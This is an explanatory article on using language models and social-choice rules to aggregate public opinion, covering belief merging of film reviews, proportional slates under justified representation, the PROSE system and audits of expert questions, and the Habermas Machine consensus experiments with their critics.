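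The merged verdict in Aghaebe and colleagues' setup is mostly a majority vote, although they present it as a compromise that avoids "collapsing disagreement through majority voting". The total distance is a sum over aspects, so the program can minimize each aspect separately. A "yes" to closure adds 25 points and a "no" adds 75. A "yes" to the trial adds 85 and a "no" adds 15. The answer with the smaller distance is always the one that more people gave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* lists the sum of Hamming distances as a majority method. The formula also allows scores between 0 and 1, and a minority with strong views can then outweigh a lukewarm majority. For example, 60 supporters at 0.6 would lose to 40 opponents at 0.

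The only provision for disagreement in the paper's appendix is that the program averages verdicts that tie for the smallest distance. If no rules link the aspects, simple yes-or-no scores tie only when they are split exactly evenly, and the average is then 0.5. Each aspect therefore gets 1, 0 or 0.5, and a 51–49 split gives the same result as unanimity. An aspect that nobody mentions also gets 0.5, because neither answer adds to the distance. The prompt that turns the verdict into sentences defines 1 and 0 but not 0.5.

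The result is stranger when people skip an aspect. Real supporters of the closure would probably not mention a trial. On that aspect, the procedure would then count only the 15 people who want one, and the verdict would become closure after a trial, as if the whole town had asked for it. The procedure keeps a minority opinion if nobody contradicts it and drops it if the majority does, and either way a reader can't tell how many people held it.

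Another way to combine the distances, "minimax", picks the verdict that leaves the most dissatisfied person as satisfied as possible. In the encyclopedia's example, three friends are choosing a birthday present. Two want to give both a book and a dinner, and the third wants to give neither. The smallest sum gives both presents, while minimax gives just one, leaving each friend one step from what they wanted. Minimax would still give just one if 200 friends wanted both, because it protects the minority by ignoring the size of each group. In the street example it changes nothing, because nobody is more than one step away from closure without a trial. In *Proportional Belief Merging*, Haret, Lackner and colleagues (2020) found that the established methods satisfy neither of two definitions of proportionality, and designed new methods that take group size into account.

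Belief merging has an advantage over voting when the aspects depend on one another. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, a defendant is liable if and only if a contract forbade an act and the defendant did it. One judge accepts both points, and the other two each accept a different one. Most judges agree that the contract forbade the act and most agree that the defendant did it, yet most deny liability, which contradicts the first two conclusions. Belief merging can exclude such combinations before it measures any distances. A town could use this to rule out plans it can't afford, but the film experiment has no such rules.

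Storing the proportions would be a simpler way to keep minority opinions visible. "Closure: 75 for, 25 against" takes up little more room than "1", and the results for REFER with true counts suggest that a model can use such figures.

### How the merged summaries scored

The experiment covered 914 films from the website Rotten Tomatoes, with about 94 short reviews each. For comparison, Aghaebe and colleagues used two other methods. Fusion-of-N gives the model all the reviews and asks it to combine them, while the other method has the model answer questions about the reviews before summarizing them. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries out of 10 on criteria that included coverage of the important opinions and contrast, meaning how clearly the summary shows that reviewers disagreed.

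| Model | Coverage, Fusion-of-N | Coverage, belief merging | Contrast, Fusion-of-N | Contrast, belief merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.03 | 6.88 | 6.66 | 5.13 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.17 | 7.13 | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.09 | 7.03 | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Llama 8B | 3.84 | 7.21 | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Llama 3B | 1.45 | 6.89 | 1.18 | 6.42 |

With all four models tested, the question-based method scored below 3 for contrast, even though its summaries were at least as similar to the website's own as the other methods' summaries were.

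Belief merging greatly improved the two Llama models' poor results but made little difference to the Qwen models. With GPT-5, the strongest of the five, contrast fell by 1.5 points, while scores for groundedness and for not confusing praise with criticism rose. Aghaebe and colleagues conclude that explicit aggregation can substitute for a more capable model. But in their sample outputs, both Llama models responded to Fusion-of-N with code or instructions rather than a summary, so part of the gain comes from giving the models seven short sentences instead of some 2,000 words of reviews. The small models also relied on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had already processed all the reviews.

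The contrast scores seem too high. GPT-5's merged summary for the film *The Words* lists the visuals and performances as strengths and the plot, writing and pacing as weaknesses, but gives no sign that critics disagreed about any of them. When given the full reviews, the same model wrote that the performances got "some praise" in a mostly negative reception. GPT-4.1, which assigned the scores, may have counted a mix of praise and criticism as contrast, when it was supposed to look for disagreement between people. The researchers checked 50 films and agreed with its scores, but they weren't independent raters.

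### Known aspects and accurate labels

A merged verdict also leaves out people's reasons. The plot of *The Words* became a 0, and the models then supplied their own criticisms, calling it "thin", "shallow", "disjointed" or "incoherent". In the street example, everything the opponents wrote about parking, taxis and caregivers would become a single digit. Sampling and REFER avoid this because the writer still sees people's own words.

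All three methods need the right categories, whether these are set in advance or come from a topic program. Film critics tend to write about plot and pacing, so seven aspects cover much of what they say, although Aghaebe and colleagues acknowledge that many reviews don't mention all seven. Consultations are less predictable. Consult's list of themes in Scotland left out reasons that people gave, and the models that Najera and colleagues tested often picked the wrong category even from a fixed list.

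Labeling errors distort the counts of rare views the most. If software misreads 5% of the answers in each direction, a 75–25 split on closure would appear as roughly 73–27, and the majority wouldn't change. But if only two residents want a trial, the software will count about seven on average, including five who never asked for one. Someone would have to read those seven answers to notice the error, which would take about a minute.

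## Choosing a set of statements in proportion to support

A town can keep disagreement visible by publishing a slate of statements instead of one verdict or paragraph. It then has to decide which groups get a statement. Election theorists have studied the same problem for committees, which also have too few seats to represent every opinion.

Letting everyone approve as many statements as they like and publishing the most approved can shut out nearly half the voters, as Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) point out in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*. If 51% of voters approve the same candidates, those candidates can take every seat. In the street example, the 60 supporters could fill a slate of five with different wordings of "close the street".

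### What a large enough group can claim

Aziz and colleagues start from the idea that when n people choose k winners, any n/k of them who agree on something deserve a winner they approve. Let Aᵢ be the set of statements that person i approves. A slate W of k statements satisfies "justified representation" if there is no group G for which all of these are true:

- |G| ≥ n/k
- at least one statement belongs to Aᵢ for every i in G
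- no statement in W belongs to Aᵢ for any i in G

With 100 residents and five statements, n/k is 20, so the 60 supporters and the 25 opponents are each entitled to a statement they approve, but the 15 who want a trial are not. The groups are defined by what people approve, so the town needs no data on age, gender or party. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) applies the rule to ranking online comments and also favors it over demographic measures of fairness.

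The rule is weak, though. A slate with one statement for closure and four about disabled access would pass, because every supporter approves something on it. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, fix this with "balanced justified representation". They replace approval with a rating uᵢ(a), which measures how well statement a captures person i's view, and they assign each person to one statement, ω(i). Every statement must stand for n/k people, rounded up or down. The slate passes if some assignment of this kind leaves no group S, statement a and rating level θ for which:

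- |S| ≥ n/k
- uᵢ(a) ≥ θ for every i in S
- uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for every i in S

Here a can be any statement that somebody could write, whether or not anyone has.

Suppose each resident gives high ratings only to statements of their own position. Each closure statement can represent 20 supporters of closure, so two can represent 40. If that leaves another 20 supporters with statements they dislike, they are just numerous enough to object, and the supporters can claim a third closure statement.

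| Position | Residents | Exact share of five statements | Statements they can claim | Residents left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street | 60 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Keep it open | 25 | 1.25 | 1 | 5 |
| Trial first | 15 | 0.75 | 0 | 15 |

No group can claim the fifth statement by itself.

Requiring a shared level θ makes it harder for a group to object. Suppose a different statement would raise ten people's ratings from 3 to 4 and ten others' from 5 to 6. All 20 would gain, but no single level is above all their old ratings and at or below all their new ones, so the slate still passes. Fish and colleagues considered counting any gain as an objection and proved that for some populations no slate could then pass.

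They also decided against "extended justified representation", a stronger rule from Aziz and colleagues that can entitle a large group to several winners. The version for ratings adds up each person's ratings of the whole slate, which can favor bland statements. For example, suppose two people could each get a statement that they rate 3 and the other person rates 0. The rule would instead give them two vague statements that both people rate 2, because each person's total would be 4 rather than 3.

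### Building the slate round by round

Fish and colleagues call their approach "generative social choice", after social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. People describe their views in free text, and a language model answers two kinds of query. A discriminative query predicts how a person would rate a statement. A generative query takes a group and a number r, and returns the statement that makes the r-th highest rating in the group as high as possible. With r = 20, the goal is a statement that at least 20 people would rate highly, however much the others dislike it.

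For 100 people and five statements, the algorithm works like this:

1. Put everyone in a pool.
2. Use the generative query, with r = 20, to get a statement for the people in the pool, and add it to the slate.
3. Use discriminative queries to predict how everyone in the pool would rate the statement, and remove the 20 people with the highest ratings.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the slate has five statements and the pool is empty.

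In the street example, the first three rounds could each produce a closure statement and remove 20 supporters. The fourth would produce a statement about access and remove 20 opponents. The last statement would then have to suit the remaining five opponents and the 15 people who want a trial. It might say "Do not close the street for good until a trial has shown that disabled residents can get home." The 15 would get a statement, but they would share it with five people who would rather have no closure.

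A short proof shows why the slate passes. Suppose 20 people were all assigned statements they rate below 5, although there was a statement that all of them would rate 5 or higher. At the start of the first round that removed any of them, all 20 were still in the pool, so the generative query could have returned that statement. The statement it did return must therefore have had at least 20 ratings of 5 or higher. The algorithm then removed the 20 people who rated it highest, so everyone who left in that round was assigned a statement they rate at least 5, which contradicts the assumption.

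The proof assumes that the generative query finds the best possible statement and that the discriminative query is always right. If the model fails to find that statement or wrongly predicts what people think of a statement, 20 people can end up without representation, and no one can tell this from the slate.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also titled *Generative Social Choice*, work out how quickly the guarantee weakens. Suppose no predicted rating is off by more than β, and the generative query always finds a statement with at least a fraction γ of the supporters the best statement would have. A modified algorithm's guarantee then covers only groups of at least (1/γ) × n/k people whose members would each gain more than 2β points. With β = 1 and γ = 0.75, a group on the street would need at least 27 people, so the 25 opponents would lose their guarantee.

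β is also the largest error, not the average one. If a single prediction on a seven-point scale could be off by three points, 2β would be 6, which is the whole scale, and the theorem would promise nothing. The slates in Boehmer and colleagues' simulations did much better than this worst case. Still, it seems wise to follow Fish and colleagues' suggestion for important decisions, which is to have participants vote on one another's statements as well as the slate, and adopt the slate only if none of those statements gives a large enough group grounds to object.

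Large populations are also a challenge for the method, since the generative query needs information about everyone in the pool. Fish and colleagues prove that a random sample is enough if people's preferences have some structure, as they probably do. The sample doesn't have to grow with the population, but the size their proof requires grows with the fourth power of the number of statements in the slate, so doubling that number would make the required sample at least 16 times larger.

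### One hundred people and five statements

Fish and colleagues tested the method in August 2024 on opinions about abortion. They recruited a sample of 100 US residents that matched the population by gender and 2020 vote. Participants answered four open questions, summed up their position in three sentences, and rated how well five example statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally").

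To test the discriminative query, the researchers gave GPT-4o a person's answers and four of their ratings, and had it predict the fifth. Over 500 predictions, the average error was 0.93 points. When two true ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time overall, and 83.3% of the time when both ratings were of the same statement. The lower figure matters more for choosing which 20 people to remove, because that step compares different people's ratings of one statement.

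These participants gave the model a lot of information, spending a median of 26 minutes writing, far more than most people would spend on a consultation about a street. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tried another method with 42 people's opinions on abortion, scoring statements by the probability a language model assigned them given a person's opinion. The scores correlated only weakly with the person's own ratings, though the correlation rose as the model received more of the opinion.

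The generative query was harder to build. GPT-4o wrote good statements for groups that already agreed but was poor at finding such groups, so the researchers used clustering software to find them. The model then wrote a statement for each cluster, and the discriminative query picked the best. In a test with 1,000 random groups of four participants, the researchers compared a generated statement with the four that the members had written themselves. They ranked the five statements by the lowest rating any member gave each one. The generated statement came first 61% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. When the model generated four statements, the best of them came first 79% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The model itself predicted the ratings in this test, so the results are weaker evidence than those from the test of the discriminative query.

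The researchers had 100 new participants rate all five statements in the final slate, then assigned 20 people to each statement so as to make the average rating as high as possible. The average was 5.31, and 84 people said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Making the assignment after seeing the ratings raised these figures. GPT-4o also wrote a comparison slate from a single prompt containing everyone's answers. That slate, assigned the same way, averaged 5.15, with 78 people in the top two categories, so most of the success didn't depend on the algorithm.

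The researchers also looked for groups that would prefer a statement from the other slate. The largest group that could object to the algorithm's slate had five members, and the largest that could object to the comparison slate had nine. Both are well below 20, but the check covered only five alternative statements per slate, while the definition covers every possible statement.

Three of the algorithm's five statements are nearly identical arguments for legal abortion. Of the other two, one is for making abortion illegal in most cases and one is in between. This fits the original 100 participants, of whom about 60 were closest to the pro-choice examples. But about eight were closest to allowing abortion in the first trimester and restricting it afterward, a position missing from the slate. The comparison slate includes a statement supporting a cutoff during pregnancy. A single pro-choice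 statement labeled "about 60 of 100 people" would have shown the same support and left room for the first-trimester position.

Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, add a preference for variety to the balanced rule to avoid near-duplicates where possible. They compared several rules for choosing among participants' own statements about protests, collected on the discussion platform Remesh. On the two controversial questions, rules based on justified representation left fewer people without a statement they approved than picking the most popular statements did. The advantage was largest for very short slates, and picking by popularity was no better than picking at random. On somewhat longer slates, a rule that aimed only for variety sometimes represented more people, though it doesn't guarantee representation to any group.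 A "bridging" rule, which favors statements approved across political groups, found the statements with the broadest support but requires data on people's politics. Remesh had predicted many of the votes, but the findings also held for a British online assembly where participants cast every vote themselves.

### Statements of different lengths

The 15 residents who want a trial get no statement because the slate has five equal places. Boehmer and colleagues replace the places with a budget of B words. A statement of c words then represents about c × n/B of the n residents, and a group can claim one if it has at least that many members. With 100 words for 100 residents, each resident accounts for one word, so the 15 can claim the 15-word statement "Close the street for a trial period first, publish the results, and only then decide." The opponents get 25 words and the supporters 60, so each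 position gets space in proportion to its support.

Boehmer and colleagues use a small example to show why the assignment has to be balanced. Nine people hold an opinion and a tenth holds the opposite one, and a statement that takes up a tenth of the budget can express either view perfectly. A slate with only these two statements passes the unbalanced version of the rule, because everyone has a statement they fully agree with. But the two statements are equally long, so a reader could easily think opinion was evenly divided. Under the balanced version, a statement of that length can stand for only one person, so the majority's view must fill nine tenths of the budget. This corrects the impression, but it fills eight tenths of the budget with repetition or unneeded detail.

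The researchers built software called PROSE around this idea and tested it on three sets of 80 patients' drug reviews and on comments from 41 people in an earlier Polis conversation in Bowling Green. Each slate had a budget of about 160 words. GPT-4o, given a different prompt from the one PROSE uses, scored from 1 to 6 how well each person's assigned statement matched their text. The researchers also drew 100 statements that PROSE had generated while running and counted how many would give a large enough group grounds to object to the slate. The table compares PROSE with a single prompt that asked GPT-4o for a proportional slate.

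| Data | Average score, PROSE | Average score, single prompt | Grounds to object, PROSE | Grounds to object, single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, all ratings equally common | 3.42 | 2.76 | 19% | 65% |
| Birth control, mostly extreme ratings | 3.87 | 3.10 | 14% | 36% |
| Obesity drug | 3.39 | 2.75 | 10% | 39% |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 | 3.06 | 5% | 13% |

A version of PROSE with five statements of unlimited length scored between 2.76 and 3.20. Its slates were two to three times as long, so letting the number of statements vary seems to help more than adding words.

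PROSE still left grounds for objection in all four cases, though perfect queries would have left none. Some of these objections may be scoring errors, because a model rated the slates instead of people. The results from the scoring prompt and the prompt used inside PROSE agreed rather poorly for the same people, so at least one of the prompts must often be wrong. The gap between PROSE and the single prompt is large enough to be encouraging, but the scores are much less convincing than the ratings from 100 people in the abortion study.

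### Auditing the questions put to experts

De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025), in *Question the Questions*, used justified representation to audit choices that people had already made. In a deliberative poll, participants discuss an issue in small groups and propose questions for a panel of experts. There is time for only a few, which a moderator usually picks. The audit gives such a slate a score:

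score = (size of the largest group that could object) × k/n

A group can object if one of the participants' proposed questions would serve every member better than the slate serves any of them. A score below 1 satisfies justified representation, and lower is better. In the street example, a slate of five with no question about access would score 25 × 5/100 = 1.25 and fail, while one that lacked only a question about the trial would score 0.75 and pass.

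Nobody had rated the questions, so De and colleagues estimated how well a question would serve a person from its cosine similarity to the question that the person had proposed. They audited 12 sessions, eight from a 2023 event on US electoral reform and four from forums on AI that Meta held in 2023 and 2024. Between 48 and 293 questions competed for 7 to 11 places. The researchers compared the moderators' slates with random ones, with 100 slates per session written by GPT-4o, and with the results of an integer program, an optimization method that searched the participants' own questions for the set with the lowest score. Averaging their results over the 12 sessions gives:

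| Slate | Average score | Sessions with a score below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 1.25 | 0 |
| Moderator's choice | 1.10 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, average slate | 0.82 | 9 |
| GPT-4o, best of 100 slates | 0.44 | 12 |
| Integer program | 0.37 | 12 |

The moderators' slates beat the random ones in nine sessions. Their worst result was 2.23, at one of the 2023 forums on AI, where a group of about 60 people could have objected and 27 would have been enough for the slate to fail. GPT-4o's average slate beat the moderator's in ten sessions. Its best slate matched or beat the integer program's in six of the eight sessions on electoral reform, but the integer program's slate was better in all four sessions on AI, which had many more questions.

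The two methods at the bottom of the table had an advantage because the researchers used the score itself to choose those slates. Moderators may care about other things, such as whether an expert can give a useful answer. In the first session on electoral reform, the integer program scored 0.42 and the moderator 0.84. But the integer program's slate includes "How can we change the system to benefit all Americans in their voting right?", while the moderator's includes a question about what it would cost to update the voting machines. The scores differ because three people could object to the integer program's slate and six could object to the moderator's. It would take eight for a slate to fail.

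Similarity is also a rough guide to what people want to hear, and the researchers couldn't ask the participants afterward. It distinguishes duplicate questions from different ones fairly well on a public dataset, and the integer program's slates still passed when De and colleagues recalculated the scores with other embedding models. But a participant may learn more from a question that had never occurred to them, which would score as a poor match.

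The audit uses the unbalanced rule, so one question can be enough for a topic that 60 people asked about. This suits questions, because an expert needs to answer each one only once, but it would be a flaw in a slate of opinions. De and colleagues have added the audit to an online deliberation platform used in more than 50 countries. Moderators can replace a vague question with a better one and check whether the new slate still passes.

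## Writing one statement that a divided group will endorse

A slate gives a council several statements, but some groups need a single text. A residents' association writing to the council, for instance, has to agree on the contents of its letter. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built the Habermas Machine to look for a statement that a group's members will endorse. The system is named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher known for his theory of how free and open discussion can lead to agreement.

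### The 2022 forerunner

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, put 3,211 people in Britain into small groups and had each person write short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, generated 16 candidate statements from the group's opinions. A second model, called a reward model, used each person's opinion to predict how strongly that person would agree with each statement. The researchers trained both models on ratings from participants.

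A formula from welfare economics then turned the predicted scores u₁, …, uₙ into one score for the group:

W = [(1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how much the least satisfied people count. At α = 0 the formula gives the average, and as α grows it approaches the group's lowest score. Suppose four of five people would rate a statement 6 and the fifth would rate it 1, while all five would rate a blander statement 4. The first statement has the higher average (5 against 4), but the blander one has the higher lowest score (4 against 1). In the experiments, though, the choice of α made no reliable difference to people's ratings.

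In more than 70% of comparisons, groups preferred these statements to those of a Chinchilla model that had only been prompted. Participants preferred the model's best statement to the best opinion from another group member 65% of the time, but those members hadn't been trying to write a compromise. In 41% of the rounds where a question had split the group, the model wrote a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with.

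Bakker and colleagues also secretly left some members' opinions out of the model's input. Those members rated the resulting statements about half a point lower on a seven-point scale than the members whose opinions were included, though they thought the writing was about as good. The statements therefore depended on what people wrote. The gap may be small because someone else in the group often shared an excluded person's view.

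A group can endorse a statement that obscures what most of its members wanted. In one published example, three people gave their views on speed limits. One wanted lower limits because of pollution and accidents, one wanted some limits lowered in built-up areas, and one thought the limits were mainly fine. The machine's statement begins by describing current limits as appropriate, then recommends stricter enforcement and turns the argument about pollution into a call to educate drivers. A reader couldn't tell from it that two of the three wanted lower limits.

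### From opinions to a revised statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, turned this into the Habermas Machine by adding a voting rule and a round of criticism. It works like this:

1. Each member of a group of about five spends five minutes writing an opinion in private.
2. The large model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
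3. A smaller reward model predicts how each member would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the same rule picks the group's statement.
6. Each member writes a private critique of that statement.
7. The machine uses the opinions, the critiques and the first statement to write revised versions, and the members rank those too.
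8. The members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The round takes about 15 minutes, and the members never talk to one another. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine infers people's preferences instead of asking for them. Members do vote in step 5, but only on statements that have already won a simulated election. If the reward model underrates a statement that they would have liked, they never see it.

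The reward model learns from pairs of statements that a person has ranked. It gives each statement a score r, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that the person prefers statement a to statement b:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement.

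### Combining five rankings

Suppose five residents of the street form a group. Two want it closed, two want it kept open and one wants a trial. The machine has written a statement for each position, and the reward model predicts these rankings:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two supporters | Close it | Hold a trial | Keep it open |
| Two opponents | Keep it open | Hold a trial | Close it |
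| One who wants a trial | Hold a trial | Keep it open | Close it |

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements two at a time. The trial beats closure by 3 to 2, because both opponents of closure prefer the trial to it. The trial also beats keeping the street open by 3 to 2, because both supporters of closure prefer the trial to an open street. A statement that beats every other one wins, so the trial wins, although it has the fewest first choices.

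Sometimes no statement beats all the others. In a group of seven, for example, closure might beat the trial 5–2, the trial might beat keeping the street open 5–2, and keeping it open might beat closure 4–3. The Schulze method then also considers indirect wins, each as strong as the weakest direct win in its chain. Closure beats keeping the street open indirectly, through the trial, with a strength of 5, while keeping it open beats closure directly with a strength of 4. Closure also beats the trial directly with a strength of 5, while the trial beats closure indirectly, through keeping the street open, with a strength of 4. Closure therefore wins.

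Tessler and colleagues chose this method because near-copies don't split the vote. Language models often produce statements that differ only slightly in wording. If the group of five had two versions of "close it" and counted only first choices, each version might get one vote, and keeping the street open would win with two. The Schulze method still compares each version with the trial, and each still loses.

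However, rankings ignore how strongly people feel. An opponent who could not reach their own front door counts the same as one who is mildly annoyed. The designers consider this safer than averaging scores, because averaging treats one person's strength of feeling as comparable with another's and may reward people who exaggerate.

### What the 2024 experiments found

Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023 with 5,734 people in Britain. To compare the machine with human mediators, they formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators received training and a bonus for each statement that the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44% of the time. The margin was modest, the mediators were amateurs, and the test included no round of critiques. The machine's statements were longer,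 at 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

Another 155 people, who weren't in the groups, found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their judgments of whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view didn't differ significantly. Those two questions come closest to measuring representativeness, so the machine's advantage seems to be mostly better writing.

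In three experiments, participants preferred the statement revised using critiques to the original 64% to 68% of the time. People might simply prefer whatever comes last, so the researchers had 245 other participants compare revisions that used their critiques with revisions that ignored them. They preferred the revisions that used their critiques.

The researchers also asked people for their positions before and after the discussions. They measured agreement as the percentage-point gap between the two sides, so a 3–2 split scores 20 and a 4–1 split scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five can add 40 points, so the average rise equals one such change in every five discussions. In the first experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

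Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without the machine, and their groups' agreement didn't change. But they didn't talk to each other either, so the experiment doesn't show that the machine works better than a conversation. The machine may not be essential, because a group's views converged by a similar amount when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's.

The researchers then repeated the procedure in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. The assembly met online for three one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions. Participants endorsed the statements about as strongly as in the earlier experiments, and agreement within groups rose again. On five questions, opinion across the assembly also moved in one direction:

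| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net-zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Views on Brexit didn't move. The evidence for the last three shifts in the table is weaker than for the first two. Every group used the machine, so some of the movement may have come from spending time on the questions. The researchers checked whether slanted statements had caused the shifts and found no significant link between the side a statement leaned toward and the direction the group moved. That test wouldn't detect a statement that was balanced overall but presented one side's arguments more persuasively. The assembly also skipped the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally hear.

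### Whose views the statements reflect

To measure how much the minority influenced a statement, Tessler and colleagues used embeddings. For each question they embedded a sentence that agreed with the proposal and one that disagreed, and drew a line between the two. They then calculated where each opinion and each group statement fell along that line. If a is the embedding of the "agree" sentence, d that of the "disagree" sentence and x that of the text, the position can be written as:

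position(x) = (x − d) · (a − d) / |a − d|²

This gives 0 for the "disagree" sentence and 1 for the "agree" sentence. The researchers then estimated a weight for each member, with all weights adding up to 1, so that the weighted sum of the members' positions came as close as possible to the position of the group's statement. The minority's weight was the total for members on the smaller side.

On average, the minority made up 29% of a group and had a proportionate weight of 0.29 in the first statement. After the critiques, its weight rose to 0.36. If everyone in the majority were at 1 and everyone in the minority at 0, the statement would have moved from 0.71 to 0.64, still closer to the majority. Tessler and colleagues think the first statement appeals to the majority and so draws more criticism from the minority, which the machine uses in its revision.

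This is a rough measure. The positions of people's opinions on the line correlated at 0.64 with the positions they reported themselves. The line also measures only how far a text leans toward yes or no, not whether it keeps the opponents' points about taxis and caregivers. A vague statement would also fall near the middle, so it would seem to give the minority extra weight even if it contained nothing they had written.

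People's own views shifted toward the majority more often than toward the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. The researchers found no evidence that groups shifted toward the majority because they had seen more statements supporting it. A minority therefore gains some influence over the text but tends to lose members.

### Should a group aim for agreement?

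Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine's designers misread Habermas. The paper says Habermas wants people to be open to agreement when they argue, but a discussion can properly end without it, and any decision stays open to challenge. The machine, however, always produces a group statement. Opponents of the street closure might prefer to tell the council that they can't accept any version of it, and a polished compromise could hide that objection. Volpe (2025) also questions what kind of agreement such a machine produces, and whether it is morally inclusive.

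Palomo Hernández also objects that participants never have to justify themselves to each other, because they write and rank alone while software does the rest. A supporter of the closure can endorse "keep access for disabled residents" without hearing from a neighbor what access would require. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the experimental results but similarly argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. People may be more honest when they write privately, but private writing can't build trust between neighbors who will have to live with the result.

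Other criticisms concern political choices in the design. A language model wrote the discussion questions from examples supplied by the researchers, who then removed questions that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández points out that the examples covered horoscopes and corporate taxes but not, for instance, regulation of large technology companies. Palomo Hernández acknowledges that a town could easily avoid this problem by setting its own questions. It would be harder to remove the assumption that a good statement is one that most members rank highly, because the training and the voting rule both depend on it.

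Palomo Hernández is also concerned that such tools deal with separate individuals and leave out the parties, unions and associations that connect a small discussion to the wider public. If the council breaks its promise on access, a disability organization can campaign against it, but five strangers who once endorsed the same paragraph probably won't. This matters most if a government uses the machine instead of meeting with such organizations. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern AI-supported deliberation.

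### The designers' case

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), the machine's designers defend a more limited role for it. They describe its texts as proposals that people can revise or reject. By "common ground" they mean points that people accept for the purposes of a discussion, even if they don't deeply believe them. A statement could say that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. The essay addresses several of the objections in Palomo Hernández's article, but it isn't a direct reply, because the designers first presented it in April 2025, before that article came out.

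That would answer much of the objection to forced consensus. But the machine selects statements by predicted endorsement, which doesn't specifically reward reporting disagreement honestly. A town that wants its disagreements on record would have to ask for them explicitly and check that they appear.

The essay is organized around a problem described by the political scientist James Fishkin, who argues that political equality, mass participation and careful deliberation are hard to achieve together. An election offers equality and mass participation without much deliberation, while a citizens' assembly offers equality and deliberation but includes only a few people.

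The designers point out that a fair voting rule doesn't ensure equality if the reward model is less accurate for some people, as it may be for those who write in non-standard English. They suggest letting participants see and correct its predictions. They also acknowledge that the 2024 system's only step to make the candidate statements diverse was removing exact duplicates. If none of the 16 candidates mentions disabled access, the voting rule can't add it.

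To include more people, the designers propose working in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, the machine would write a statement for each table, and it would then combine the statements in groups of ten until one was left. People could inspect the text at every level. The experiments used groups of only about five people, and the designers warn that seeking endorsement from very large groups could produce short, bland statements.

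Layers could also weaken minorities. If a quarter of the thousand residents oppose the closure and tables are assigned at random, opponents will be a majority at only about two of the 100 tables. If each statement followed its table's majority, the opponents' view would go from 25% of residents to about 2% of the statements entering the second layer. The proportional weights found in 2024 would prevent this, but only if they held at every layer, which the experiments didn't test.

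The designers acknowledge that the machine doesn't check facts, so misinformed opinions can produce a misinformed statement. They suggest that AI could also give participants reliable information and help them clarify their views before the group meets. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) provides some evidence for the second idea. In an experiment with 1,173 people in 391 small groups, those who first reflected with a chatbot's help went on to have better group discussions than those who reflected unaided or not at all. The improvement was about 0.3 standard deviations and was largest where people disagreed.

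### Related tests since 2024

Several later studies are relevant to the method but don't repeat the original experiments. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* ran a version of the Habermas Machine on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, and varied the number of candidates from 1 to 50. Adding candidates didn't clearly improve the scores, and a simpler method that picked the best of several drafts scored better throughout. The scores were computed automatically from the probability a model assigns to a statement, not from people's ratings. The result is a reason to test the simulated election again with newer models, but it doesn't overturn the finding from human participants.

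Alsobay (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, tested AI in a different role, as a facilitator of live discussions. In the experiment, 281 groups, totaling 1,475 people, had to choose a city for a sporting event, with the relevant information spread among the members. GPT-4o got the groups to share more of it, mainly by drawing in the least active members. But neither the AI nor human facilitators significantly improved the final choice. Better participation may therefore not lead to better decisions, and the Habermas Machine experiments didn't measure whether the groups' conclusions were good.

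In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), AI mediators reduced negative emotion more than novice human mediators did. The AI mediators also suggested more trade-offs, but the evidence that they helped people reach better deals was marginal. Like the 2024 study, this one compared AI with beginners, so neither shows how AI would compare with professional mediators.

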